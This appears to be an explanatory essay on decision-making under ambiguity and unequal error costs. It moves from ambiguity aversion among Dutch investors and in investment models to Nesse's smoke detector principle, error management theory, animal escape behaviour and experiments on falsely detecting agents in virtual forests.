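Ellsberg expected to find ambiguity wherever information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and gave the results of research and development as one example. Investments seem to fit that description well. In *Ambiguity attitudes for real-world sources*, Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 Dutch investors in the spring of 2018 to test whether ambiguity aversion extends to investments.

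The researchers offered each investor €15 if, for example, the Amsterdam share index rose by at least 4 per cent over the next month. The alternative was a stated chance of winning €15, which they varied to find the point where the investor switched. They then did the same for a bet that the index would not rise by 4 per cent. Suppose someone values the bet on a rise the same as a 25 per cent chance, and the bet against a rise the same as a 60 per cent chance. One of the two bets must win, so the figures would add up to 100 for someone who doesn't mind ambiguity. Here they add up to 85, and the missing 15 points measure the person's aversion to ambiguity. The method works for both optimists and pessimists, because a stronger belief in a rise increases one figure and lowers the other.

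On average, 17 points were missing for each of the Amsterdam index and Bitcoin. Across the investments in the survey, about 58 per cent of people were averse to ambiguity, 30 per cent sought it and 12 per cent were neutral. An earlier study found an average of 14 points among Dutch investors betting on Ellsberg urns, so the aversion seems to be about as strong for real assets.

People were a little less averse when they knew the investment. The shortfall was 16 points for shares in a company the investor had named as familiar, and 21 points for a world share index. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a test of all four investments together could not quite rule out equal aversion to all four. Only 55 per cent of investors could name a familiar company, and the rest answered questions about the electronics firm Philips.

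Familiarity had a clearer effect on how much ambiguity people perceived. Someone with no idea of the odds will value a bet on a narrow range of returns almost as highly as a bet on a wide one. Anantanasuwong and colleagues used this to score perceived ambiguity from 0 to 1. The average was 0.64 for the familiar company and between 0.72 and 0.75 for the other investments, compared with 0.35 for urns in the earlier study. Investors with more financial knowledge perceived less ambiguity. The study found no significant difference in their aversion to it, although Knowledge at Wharton reports that they were less averse.

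People can feel sure of the odds without knowing them. Ellsberg warned that people who dislike ambiguity will tend to stick with what they already do, even when the risk is high. He added that their confidence in it may come from ignoring "some treacherous possibilities". An investor who puts everything into one well-known company could easily make this mistake.

The study provides less evidence about what people do with their money. Investors who perceived less ambiguity about an asset were more likely to own it, but they may have learned about it because they owned it. Ambiguity aversion had no reliable connection with ownership, except that more averse investors were less likely to hold Bitcoin. Only 2.4 per cent of the sample, or about seven people, owned any cryptocurrency. Many answers were careless or confused. For any given investment, about a quarter of people valued narrow ranges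 of returns more highly, on average, than wider ranges that contained the narrow ones.

Anantanasuwong and colleagues add that people often seek ambiguity when a gain is unlikely or when they face a loss. Ellsberg's players stood to win $100, so their choices are a poor guide to how people react to a vague threat.

### When ambiguity deters investment

Economists have also calculated how ambiguity aversion would affect investment if people applied it consistently. In *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions*, Heal, Flammer and colleagues (2025) compare an ambiguous project with an equivalent risk, which they construct by averaging over all the probabilities that might be correct, as though a lottery had picked one set of them.

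One example is a conservation project abroad. For each unit of money invested, the project returns between 0.8 and 1.2 units in local currency, and the exchange rate varies over the same range. Both average 1, so the investor gets back 1 unit on average. A safe alternative pays 0.9. An investor who knows the odds should put at least some money into the project. A maxmin investor who cannot rule out any odds considers the worst case, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and invests nothing in the project.

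This applies the maxmin rule even more harshly than in the three-colour urn, where the player at least knows how many balls are red. Shares can always do worse than a savings account, so an investor who reasoned this way would never buy any. Most of the Dutch investors were averse to ambiguity, yet all of them owned shares, funds, bonds or options.

The smooth ambiguity model is less extreme. An investor considers all the probabilities that might be correct but gives extra weight to the unfavourable ones. Suppose a project will return 1.1 on average if one forecast is right and 0.8 if another is, and the investor thinks the forecasts equally likely. The overall average is 0.95, which beats a safe 0.9. But an averse investor might act as though the worse forecast had a 70 per cent chance of being right. The average then becomes

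0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.89

and the investor turns the project down.

Heal and Lucchetta (2026), in *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions*, extend this model from a short list of forecasts to a continuous range. They separate the value an asset would have as an ordinary risk from the reduction in value caused by ambiguity, and find that investors who are more averse to ambiguity want to hold less of the asset.

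Heal and colleagues go further, arguing that there will always be projects that investors accept as a risk and reject under ambiguity, and never the reverse. In the smooth model, this seems to hold only when the investor must invest either a substantial sum or nothing. Someone who invests one dollar will be almost equally well off whichever forecast is right, so they have almost no reason to give the worse one extra weight. If the project beats the safe alternative on a plain average, even an ambiguity-averse investor should put in a little.

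The claim also assumes that investors are averse to ambiguity, but 30 per cent of the Dutch investors sought it and would presumably give more weight to the favourable forecasts. Even for averse investors, ambiguity can make a project more attractive if it also affects the alternative. Heal and colleagues cite a companion paper in which uncertain regulation affects the returns on green and conventional investments in opposite ways and can encourage green investment.

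## A noise in the forest: why false alarms can be the right policy

In Ellsberg's problems, the worst result is a missed prize. A walker who hears a noise in the forest could die by ignoring a lion, but would waste only a little energy by running from the wind.

Randolph Nesse, who works on evolutionary medicine, uses this difference in *The smoke detector principle* (2018) to explain why healthy people and animals so often panic when there is no danger. He compares the body's defences to a smoke detector. A detector that goes off whenever someone burns the toast is annoying, but one that stays silent during a fire is far worse, so the false alarms are worth tolerating.

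### When to run

A walker hears a noise in the forest and doesn't know what made it. Suppose running uses 100 calories, a lion attack does as much harm as losing 10,000, and a walker who runs always gets away.

| | Lion | No lion |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 100 | 100 |
| Stay | 10,000 | 0 |

Running costs 100 calories whatever made the noise. If p is the probability of a lion, staying costs p × 10,000 calories on average. Running is therefore cheaper when

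p × 10,000 > 100

which means when p is above 1 per cent. In general, the walker should run when p is greater than the cost of running divided by the cost of an attack. Foster and Kokko's condition for believing in a doubtful pattern, pb > c, has the same form.

The calories stand in for survival and reproduction, but 10,000 calories is only four or five days' food, which understates the harm of a lion attack. Nesse's earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), used 300 calories for a flight and 300,000 for an attack. With those figures, fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is greater than one in a thousand.

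Nesse concludes from the 1 per cent threshold that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms. This is true only of noises exactly at the threshold, but the walker also runs from noises that are more likely to be lions. Suppose the walker runs from 300 noises, of which 100 have a 1 per cent chance of being a lion, 100 a 5 per cent chance and 100 a 30 per cent chance. On average, 36 will be lions, so 88 per cent of the alarms will be false. The 2005 paper is more precise, because it applies its figure of 999 false alarms in 1,000 only to flights "at this response threshold". Even so, false alarms can greatly outnumber real ones. Nesse writes in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, "I could not at first believe my calculations."

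Running doesn't always work. Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, gives a more general rule that compares the burden of a defence with the harm it prevents. If running reduces the average harm from a lion from 10,000 calories to 5,000, the threshold for running doubles to 2 per cent. If running prevented only 100 calories of harm, it would not be worth the effort even with the lion in plain view.

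The general rule also applies to several dangers combined. Suppose a noise has a 0.6 per cent chance of being a lion and a 2 per cent chance of being a wild boar, and that running saves 10,000 calories if it is a lion and 3,000 if it is a boar. Each danger alone justifies spending only 60 calories, but together they justify spending 120, so the walker should run.

### Why unclear odds matter so little here

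To decide to run, the walker only needs to know that the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. People who defend the claim about intuition often point out that threats are ambiguous, and the walker may well have no idea whether the chance is 2 per cent or 60 per cent. Running is the right choice throughout that range because it uses 100 calories, while staying loses 200 on average if the chance is 2 per cent and 6,000 if it is 60 per cent.

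Suppose a bettor can win or lose $100 on an even-money bet, and the chance of winning is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent. On average the bet loses $20 at 40 per cent and gains $20 at 60 per cent. This range is much narrower than the walker's, but the bettor can't tell from it whether to take the bet, because it includes the break-even point of 50 per cent.

A range of probabilities leaves the choice unclear only if it includes the threshold at which the better choice changes. When one mistake is far worse than the other, that threshold is close to 0 or 100 per cent, so even a wide range can lie entirely on one side of it.

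The same is true of money. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) describes a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of winning $10,000 and a 99 per cent chance of losing $1. The gamble breaks even when the chance of winning is about 0.01 per cent, so anyone should accept it even if they know only that the chance is between 0.1 and 5 per cent.

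The walker may be unsure of the costs as well as the odds. Nesse admits that the cost of failing to flee is hard to estimate, because it depends partly on how easily the prey could still escape. If an attack costs between 5,000 and 300,000 calories, the threshold is between 2 per cent and 0.03 per cent. A walker who is sure the chance of a lion is at least 5 per cent should still run.

The decision is harder when the probability could be above or below 1 per cent. Suppose the chance of a lion is between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Running wastes 90 calories on average at the bottom of this range and saves 400 at the top. The expected loss from staying rises in proportion to the probability, so a walker who can judge how likely each probability is can use their weighted average. If 0.1 and 5 per cent seem equally likely, the average is 2.55 per cent, and the walker should run. If 0.1 per cent seems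 nine times as likely as 5 per cent, the average is 0.59 per cent, and the walker should stay. A maxmin walker would run in both cases.

Ambiguity does matter here, since the answer depends on a guess about the odds. But the walker can often do something between running and staying. Nesse has a separate rule for defences that come in degrees, which is to increase the defence until a little more of it would do more harm than it prevents. Suppose that stopping to look round uses 2 calories and prevents a fifth of the harm from a lion. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 0.1 per cent. Running uses another 98 calories and prevents another 8,000 calories of harm, so it becomes the better choice when the chance of a lion reaches about 1.2 per cent. A walker who is unsure whether the odds are above or below 1 per cent will often do best to stop and look.

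### Hearing better and running sooner

So far the walker has started with a probability, or at least a range, but in practice he or she has to judge it from the noise. In Nesse's 2005 paper, an impala hears a noise behind a bush that is too loud to be a mouse but not loud enough to be definitely a lion. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, analyses such judgements by separating an animal's sensitivity (how well it can tell a lion's noise from a harmless one) from its threshold (how loud a noise has to be before it runs).

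In a hypothetical forest, lions make 100 of every 10,000 noises. Lion noises are louder than harmless ones on average, but some lion noises are quiet and some harmless ones are loud. Loudness in each group follows a bell curve, and the averages are two standard deviations apart.

The best threshold is easiest to find with odds. Before the walker takes account of the loudness, the odds of a lion are 1 to 99. The loudness changes them as follows:

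odds of a lion = 1/99 × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more typical that loudness is of lions than of harmless noises. A probability of 1 per cent is also odds of 1 to 99, so the walker should run whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1. In this forest, the ratio is above 1 for any noise louder than the midpoint between the two averages.

The table compares this threshold with a lower one, at the average loudness of harmless noises, and a higher one, at the average loudness of lions. The last row is for a walker with sharper hearing, for whom the two averages are four standard deviations apart.

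| Walker | Lions avoided, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Total cost in calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 84 | 1,571 | 324,000 |
| Lower threshold | 98 | 4,950 | 528,000 |
| Higher threshold | 50 | 225 | 528,000 |
| Sharper hearing, best threshold | 98 | 225 | 55,000 |

The walker would lose a million calories by running from every noise, and the same number by never running. With ordinary hearing and the best threshold for running, 95 per cent of the walker's runs are false alarms. A walker who runs more readily avoids more lions but also runs needlessly more often. Sharper hearing reduces both missed lions and needless runs, and the share of runs that are false alarms falls to 70 per cent.

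*Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* uses the example of a jellyfish, *Aglantha digitale*, that has to decide from ambiguous touches whether to swim away. More elaborate receptors and nerve circuits would help it recognise predators, but they use energy. Natural selection can also change how strong a touch has to be before the jellyfish flees.

The exact figures in such examples mean little. Nesse looked for data on how much the cues of danger overlap with harmless ones and found none. He thought the overlap must usually be modest, since our alarms do not go off all the time, but added that the amount of anxiety people feel without apparent danger could suggest the opposite.

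### Error management theory

Error management theory applies the same reasoning to human judgement in general. According to the theory, natural selection favours a bias towards whichever error was less harmful over evolutionary history. Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed it in 2000 to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest and women tend to underestimate men's willingness to commit. They argued that the worse mistake for men was missing a chance to mate, and the worse mistake for women was trusting a man who then left.

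Haselton and Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), explain the general theory using an animal that sees what could be a snake or a stick. There are nine sticks for every snake, and the animal loses 1 unit by moving away from a stick. If it also loses only 1 unit by overlooking a snake, it should move away only from objects that look at least nine times as typical of snakes as of sticks. If it loses 50 units by overlooking a snake, it should move away even from something that looks five times as typical of a stick.

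The theory also predicts too much optimism when missing an opportunity is worse than trying and failing. This is why Haselton and Nettle's title refers to a paranoid optimist.

Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues go further in *The evolution of error* (2013), suggesting that the theory can account for most, if not all, psychological biases. They argue that the two possible mistakes in a decision almost never do equal harm, so biases should be the norm. This makes the theory hard to test, because a researcher who finds a bias can usually think of a reason why the opposite mistake used to be more harmful. The theory is more convincing when researchers can independently estimate the harm each mistake would do, as they can at least roughly for a snake or a lion.

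Johnson and colleagues also say that the principle applies under uncertainty, where nobody can predict the true probability precisely. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the walker only has to be unsure whether a particular noise is a lion. Even if the walker in the 10,000-noise forest knew every figure in the table, they would still do best with 95 per cent false alarms.

### Caution without false beliefs

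The most important criticism of the theory is that people can act cautiously without holding false beliefs. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, distinguish a bias in behaviour from a bias in belief. One of their examples is the winnower, a farm machine that blows chaff away from wheat. A farmer who would rather keep some chaff than lose wheat can turn the blower down. The machine will then leave chaff in more often than it blows wheat away, even though the farmer has no false belief about the wheat.

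Suppose a walker knows that lions make exactly 2 per cent of the noises in a forest and has nothing else to go on. The walker should run at every noise, and 98 per cent of those runs will be false alarms even though the walker's belief is perfectly accurate. McKay and Efferson use the same numbers for a man who approaches every woman he meets.

If this is all that error management theory means, it is just a version of expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability and how much it matters to them. McKay and Efferson blame some of the confusion on Haselton and Nettle, who define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, a walker who runs from a noise believes there is a lion, even if the walker would bet that there isn't one.

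Differences in cost can have a large effect on behaviour without any help from beliefs. If a miss costs z times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is

1 / (1 + z)

When both mistakes are equally harmful, z is 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent. If a miss does twice as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 33 per cent, and if it does ten times as much, to 9 per cent. Raising z further can lower the threshold by at most another 9 percentage points. In Nesse's example z is 99, because a walker who ignores a lion loses 9,900 calories more than one who runs, and a false alarm uses 100.

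A false belief can even make things worse. Suppose a walker already runs whenever the chance of a lion seems to be 1 per cent or more, but also imagines every probability to be three times its true value. This walker will run from a noise with a 0.4 per cent chance of being a lion, in effect allowing for the danger twice, and waste 60 calories on average each time. The same belief could distort other decisions, such as whether to gather food in the forest at all.

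McKay and Efferson accept that false beliefs could still be adaptive if something prevented accurate ones from evolving. For instance, the brain circuits needed to estimate probabilities correctly might use too much energy. Two errors could then partly cancel each other out. Johnson and colleagues similarly reply that a biased belief might have used fewer resources, been faster or been easier to evolve than a policy of acting cautiously.

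These possibilities are reasonable, but they remain speculative for predators. A low threshold can also be fast and take little effort, because an animal that bolts at any loud noise does not have to calculate a probability.

It is hard to judge people's intuition from their behaviour. Someone who runs from a noise made by the wind may overestimate the chance of a lion, or may judge that chance accurately and run because a lion could kill them.

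### An experiment that separates costs from beliefs

Efferson, McKay and Fehr tried to separate the two by independently varying the costs and the wording of a guessing game. In a Zurich laboratory, 670 people guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. A die decided the state, with a one-third chance of red and two-thirds of blue. Each player then received a private hint that was right 60 per cent of the time.

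In some sessions, players gained 3 Swiss francs for a right guess and lost 3 for a wrong one. In other sessions, they gained or lost 6 francs if the state was red and 3 if it was blue. In those sessions, guessing blue when the state was red cost 12 francs compared with guessing right, twice as much as the opposite mistake.

A player who combines the odds and the hint correctly will put the chance of red at 43 per cent after a red hint and 25 per cent after a blue one. When the costs are equal, the threshold for guessing red is 50 per cent, so the best policy is to guess blue every time. When the costs are unequal, the threshold falls to 33 per cent, so the player should guess red after every red hint, even though blue is still more likely.

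The real players changed their guesses in the same direction. They chose red 16.9 per cent of the time when costs were equal and 58.8 per cent when costs were unequal. Since they knew the odds, this clearly shows people accepting more false alarms under risk, without ambiguity.

They may have overdone it slightly, as only about 47 per cent of hints should be red on average. But in some sessions players could see others' earlier guesses, which also affected their choices. When the costs were unequal, some of these groups settled mostly on red and others mostly on blue.

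To test for a bias in belief, the researchers changed the wording in some sessions. Instead of reading that their income would rise or fall if the state was red, players read "We will reward you" or "We will punish you". The researchers wanted to trigger a tendency to suspect hidden agents, which some psychologists think humans evolved because hostile strangers were dangerous. The new wording had no detectable effect.

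This is only weak evidence against such a tendency. A sentence on a computer screen may be too mild to make anyone suspect a hidden enemy, and Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have triggered the bias. In their model, a bias also has to be fairly strong to consistently move people's beliefs away from the truth, so a weak one could easily go unnoticed. The evidence about costs is much stronger, since doubling the cost of one mistake more than tripled the number of red guesses.

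Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, accepts that people have biased beliefs but argues that they learn them rather than inherit them. For example, studies have found that women who are past menopause or especially want a committed relationship do not show the usual doubts about men's intentions. Fox takes this as a sign that women learn to doubt men when misplaced trust would have serious consequences for them. It could equally be a sign that people inherit a bias that adjusts to their circumstances. Fox allows that we may well inherit biases in perception and in emotional responses such as fear, the biases most likely to affect someone who hears a noise in the forest.

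### The costs of running too often

Some caution is useful. In *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, Meacham and Bergstrom (2016) cite evidence that people who are not very prone to anxiety survive less well than people with average levels, partly because they have more accidents in early adulthood.

But the 1 per cent rule can lead to too much caution because it treats each noise separately. Suppose a walker hears 50 noises a day, each with a 2 per cent chance of being a lion. Under the rule, the walker would run 50 times and use 5,000 calories, roughly twice what an adult normally eats in a day. Long before the fiftieth noise, the walker would be exhausted and hungry, so another run would do much more harm than the first.

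In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) model an animal that has to eat as well as avoid predators. The animal uses one unit of energy each period and gains two if it feeds instead of fleeing. It dies if it runs out of energy or feeds while a predator is present, and it needs ten units to reproduce.

In this model, as the chance of a predator rises from 5 to 20 per cent, the animal should wait for a stronger signal before it flees. The usual version of signal detection theory implies the opposite, that prey should flee more readily where predators are more common. The model favours waiting because fleeing only postpones the meal, and the animal will have to face the same danger later with less energy. Where predators are rare, it can run from a doubtful noise and still have plenty of safe opportunities to eat.

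This result depends on the danger lasting and on fleeing reducing the animal's reserves. If the predators are likely to leave soon, the animal should hide and eat later. Trimmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which cichlid fish that had lived with high risk reacted less strongly to signs of danger, but they call the overall evidence for this pattern somewhat mixed. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of unimodal and multimodal predation risk assessment*, a study of birds, also notes that uncertainty can favour overreaction in some cases, but that in others a full response sacrifices too much.

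Frequent false alarms can also make people ignore real ones. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements* reports that in Cape Town, cooking, cigarettes and steam set off smoke alarms so often that residents gradually stopped reacting, and many households took their alarms down.

### How caution prevents learning

A walker who runs from every noise never finds out what made it. Meacham and Bergstrom show how this can trap an animal in needless fear, even if it learns in the best possible way.

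In their example, a fox keeps finding burrows and can either dig or walk on. Each burrow contains either a rabbit or a badger. The fox gains 1 unit if it digs and finds a rabbit, and loses 1 unit if it finds a badger. Badgers live in a quarter of the burrows in good country and three-quarters in bad country. The fox does not know which kind of country it lives in and starts by treating the two as equally likely.

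Each badger triples the odds that the country is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. A fox that has met one more badger than rabbits should put the probability of bad country at 75 per cent. It should still dig again, even though it will probably lose by doing so, because it may discover that the country is good and benefit at many later burrows. Once it has met two more badgers than rabbits, the probability is 90 per cent, and the best policy is to stop digging permanently.

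Some foxes in good country will be unlucky enough to reach this point. Let h be the chance that a fox that keeps digging ever gets one badger ahead. With probability 1/4 it meets a badger at the first burrow. Otherwise it finds a rabbit, and the badgers then have to gain on the rabbits twice. This gives

h = 1/4 + 3/4 × h²

and the relevant solution is h = 1/3. The chance of ever getting two badgers ahead is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or 11.1 per cent. This matches Meacham and Bergstrom's result that 11.1 per cent of foxes in good country wrongly think it is bad after 20 burrows. In bad country only 0.2 per cent make the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too optimistic keeps digging and soon meets more badgers.

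A less cautious rule would help some of the unlucky foxes but reduce the average payoff. The policy with the best average payoff can therefore leave a minority of foxes much too cautious.

Meacham and Bergstrom also consider a fox that can listen at the burrow before it decides. Badgers tend to be noisier than rabbits, but the difference is smaller in bad country, and a fox that meets a badger now loses 19 units. Even a fox that walks away learns a little from what it hears, so it can't stay mistaken forever. Wrong pessimism is still more common than wrong optimism after 20 burrows. In good country 8.8 per cent of foxes are wrongly pessimistic, while 4.5 per cent of those in bad country are wrongly optimistic.

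Ambiguity matters more in this model than for a single noise. A walker can sensibly run from one noise without knowing whether the chance of a lion is 2 or 60 per cent, but a walker who always runs may never learn that the true chance in this forest is close to zero.

Meacham and Bergstrom suggest that something similar may contribute to anxiety disorders. They concede that the model leaves out fears that help cause the feared outcome, such as exam nerves that lead to bad marks. But it fits the success of exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear and discover that nothing terrible happens.

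## Tests of the forest claim in animals, sounds and virtual forests

The walker's 1 per cent threshold comes from invented figures, but biologists can test part of the theory on animals. They walk towards an animal and measure how close they get before it flees, which is called the flight initiation distance. If caution depends on what an animal could lose by staying or fleeing, it should flee from farther away when staying is more dangerous, and let a predator come closer when it would lose more by fleeing.

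### When animals flee

Most of this research builds on a model that the biologists Ydenberg and Dill published in 1986. *FEAR, Spontaneity, and Artifact in Economic Escape Theory* (Cooper, Samia and Blumstein, 2015) explains the model, in which an animal watches a predator approach. As the predator gets nearer, staying becomes more dangerous, and the animal loses less by fleeing because it has already had more time to eat. It should flee when the danger of staying equals the loss from fleeing.

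Suppose the predator is d metres away, and that staying costs 400/d and fleeing costs d, in the same units of survival and reproduction. The costs are equal when

400/d = d

which means at 20 metres. For an animal so hungry that lost feeding time matters four times as much, fleeing costs 4d, and it should wait until the predator is 10 metres away. If the predator is four times as dangerous, staying costs 1,600/d, and the animal should flee at 40 metres.

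In a later model by Cooper and Frederick, the animal chooses the distance that leaves it best off on average, by maximising

(prospects now + gain from waiting) × chance of survival

where "prospects" means its expected future reproduction. The table uses invented figures to compare an animal that has prospects of 10 with one that has prospects of 50.

| Distance at which it flees | Gain from waiting | Chance of survival | Result with prospects of 10 | Result with prospects of 50 |
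|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0 | 100% | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 20 m | 1 | 99% | 10.9 | 50.5 |
| 10 m | 2 | 95% | 11.4 | 49.4 |
| 5 m | 2.5 | 80% | 10.0 | 42.0 |

The animal with poor prospects should wait until the predator is 10 metres away. The other should leave at 20 metres, because it has more to lose.

Cooper and colleagues cite hundreds of studies that support these models' predictions. Animals flee from farther away when a predator approaches quickly or directly, or when they are a long way from a refuge. They let it come closer when fleeing would mean abandoning food or company, though fewer studies have looked at this. In *Feedback on Escape Behavior of Birds Under Different Hunger Pressure*, Bao, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that white wagtails and white-browed laughingthrushes in winter let people come closer in the early morning, after a night without food, than in the evening.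 Hunger is the likely reason, although other conditions may also change over the day.

In most of these studies, a researcher plays the predator and can control the speed and direction of the approach. The researcher does not intend to harm the animal, so almost every flight is a false alarm. How readily animals flee depends on what they would lose by leaving.

The evidence that animals flee at the best possible distance is much weaker. *Can we use antipredator behavior theory to predict wildlife responses to high-speed vehicles?* notes that the escape models mainly predict the direction of an effect, because nobody has measured how much an animal benefits from waiting a few more seconds.

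In 2003, Blumstein reported that birds fled from farther away when the researcher began walking from farther away, a common finding that came as a surprise. One explanation is that watching a predator uses attention the animal needs for feeding, so an animal that has already been watching for a while loses less by leaving. This fits the evidence from lizards, which flee early only in some conditions. Many lizards ambush their prey and can watch for predators while they hunt. If the explanation is right, a walker who stops to look round should not keep looking for long.

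The pattern could also be partly arithmetic, because an animal can't flee from farther away than the approach began. If animals fled at random points during an approach, they would flee at 50 metres on average when the researcher started at 100 metres, and at 10 metres when the researcher started at 20. Researchers can also mistake an ordinary movement for an escape, and a longer approach gives them more time to make this mistake.

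### Approaching sounds

A walker often hears an animal before seeing it. In experiments published around 2000, the psychologist John Neuhoff found that listeners think a tone changes more when it gets louder than when it gets quieter by the same amount. Listeners also tend to judge an approaching sound source as closer than a receding one at the same distance, and to expect it to arrive sooner than it does.

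Neuhoff explains the bias as a margin of safety. An animal 20 metres away and running at 10 metres a second will arrive in two seconds. A listener who expects it in one and a half seconds has half a second to spare, but one who expects it in two and a half is too late.

This may be a case of biased perception as well as cautious behaviour. Someone who has to press a button when a sound arrives may press early to be safe. But a listener gains nothing by exaggerating how much louder a tone has become, so that result is harder to explain as caution. Still, the bias concerns the distance and timing of a sound that really is approaching, so it doesn't show that people mistake the wind for an animal.

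### A device for detecting agents

Some researchers think that people mistake the sound of wind for animals because humans are born ready to perceive agents (people, animals or other beings that act on purpose). The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed in 1980 that people often mistake ambiguous things for human-like agents. The psychologist Justin Barrett later named this supposed tendency the hyperactive agency detection device. Both argued that it evolved because overlooking an agent is usually worse than imagining one. They were trying to explain why people believe in gods and spirits, but the device should also affect how people perceive an ordinary forest.

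According to Marc Andersen's *Predictive coding in agency detection* (2017), Guthrie expects the bias towards detecting agents to be about equally strong in most situations, whereas Barrett expects it to increase when people feel hunted or are hunting. Andersen objects that Barrett never specified how the detection device works, which makes it hard to predict when it will go wrong. The device has to be sensitive enough to detect agents that aren't there, yet accurate enough for people to hunt large animals together.

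Andersen prefers predictive processing, an account in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and combines those predictions with the evidence it receives. The predictions have more influence when the evidence is poor.

Suppose a walker has heard that somebody is 95 per cent likely to be in a clearing, which is odds of 19 to 1. The walker looks and sees nobody. On a clear day, seeing nobody might be 100 times as likely if the clearing is empty as if somebody is there, so the odds fall to 19 to 100, or 16 per cent. In fog, it might be only twice as likely, so the odds fall to 19 to 2, and the walker should still be 90 per cent sure that somebody is there. A walker who had heard that the chance was 5 per cent would put it at about 3 per cent after seeing nobody, even in fog.

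On this account, people falsely detect agents when their expectations are high and the evidence is poor, and they need no special device to do so. Danger makes a difference only if it changes how likely people think they are to meet an agent.

### What people expect to find

Andersen and colleagues tested the account by having people look for beings in a virtual forest that contained none. Szymanek, Homan and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Effects of expectations and sensory unreliability on voice detection*. Andersen's team told one group that they had a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one being, and told the other group that the chance was 5 per cent. Everyone explored the forest in both clear weather and thick mist. People who expected beings made many more false detections. Mist also increased false detections, but by much less.

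Szymanek and colleagues then ran their own test with sounds. Blindfolded participants listened to 120 five-second recordings of a forest at night. Half the recordings also contained a man's voice saying a made-up word, and half had white noise added. The researchers told one group that 75 per cent of the recordings contained a voice, and the other that 25 per cent did. The table shows the average number of mistakes among the 104 people in the analysis.

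| What people were told | White noise | False alarms, out of 30 | Misses, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% contain a voice | No | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 75% contain a voice | Yes | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 25% contain a voice | No | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 25% contain a voice | Yes | 2.4 | 11.6 |

People who expected more voices reported more of them, including voices that were not there. The researchers found no difference between the groups in how well they could tell whether a voice was present, so expectation seems to have changed only how readily people answered "yes". This effect was larger with white noise, as predictive processing implies, but most of the increase came from the group that expected few voices, who became more reluctant to report one.

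Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Szymanek and colleagues consider this unlikely because the instructions had a larger effect when there was noise. Their argument isn't entirely convincing, since participants who want to please the researchers can also do so more easily when the recording is unclear.

Changing one's expectations in response to information is reasonable, and it is different from an inborn tendency to imagine agents. Participants had no obvious reason to doubt the percentages they were told, and they first heard ten practice recordings that contained either seven voices or three. A walker who knows that a forest is full of bears should likewise be more willing to think that a noise is a bear.

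### Does threat make people perceive agents?

Barrett's version of the theory implies that frightened people should make more false detections. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) tested this in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, which reports six experiments with 233 people. In the first four, participants watched moving dots and decided whether some formed a walking human figure. In the fifth, they judged whether shapes were moving intentionally, and in the sixth, they listened for a voice in white noise. The table shows how the researchers tried to frighten participants and how anxious participants said they felt, on a scale from 1 to 5.

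| People tested | Threat | Comparison | Anxiety with threat | Anxiety in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Photos such as a snake, a gun and a knife | Photos such as skydivers and fireworks | – | – |
| 33 | The same threatening photos | Photos such as a dirty toilet and a cockroach | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| 31 | Horror music | Neutral music | 2.55 | 1.87 |
| 63 | Horror music | Neutral music, for a separate group | – | – |
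| 45 | Horror music | Neutral music | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| 31 | A dark virtual basement | A virtual desert | 2.82 | 1.80 |

Threat did not make people significantly more inclined to report an agent or an intention in any of the experiments. The basement frightened people most, but they were if anything less inclined to report a voice there than in the desert.

In all five experiments on detecting a human figure or voice, people leaned towards answering that nobody was there. They falsely detected an agent on about 26 per cent of trials without one, but false alarms alone don't show a bias, because anyone judging unclear signals will make mistakes in both directions. Half the dot displays and recordings contained an agent, and neither kind of mistake was worse than the other, so an unbiased person would have had equal rates of false alarms and misses.

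The experiment with moving shapes was the exception. People saw intention in 55 per cent of films in which the shapes moved randomly and in 10 per cent of those in which they bounced around mechanically. Overall, participants leaned slightly towards seeing intention, but horror music did not strengthen this tendency.

Maij and colleagues credit McKay with pointing out that a built-in bias can be isolated only in a setting where mistakes have no consequences, though this may seem an unfair test of a theory about harmful mistakes. If missing an agent had worse consequences than a false alarm, any sensible person would report more agents, whatever they perceived.

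The experiments have other weaknesses. A photo of a gun doesn't make a walking figure of dots any more dangerous, so participants may have seen no connection between the threat and the task. In the second experiment, the threatening photos did not make people more anxious than the comparison photos did. The researchers also chose the number of participants assuming a fairly large effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

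Across four of the experiments, people who saw the world as more dangerous were slightly more likely to report agents. The threatening conditions did not strengthen this tendency. It may reflect a lasting difference between people, perhaps in how anxious they are, more than a reaction to a particular threat.

### Hostile beings in an empty forest

Tratner and colleagues (2020), in *Fear the unseen*, also used a virtual forest with no agents in it. They asked 107 students to click whenever they thought someone or something else was there. Dolan (2020), in *VR study shows how easy it is to get people to incorrectly think...*, reports that 90 per cent clicked at least once in about half an hour, and that the average was 13 false detections.

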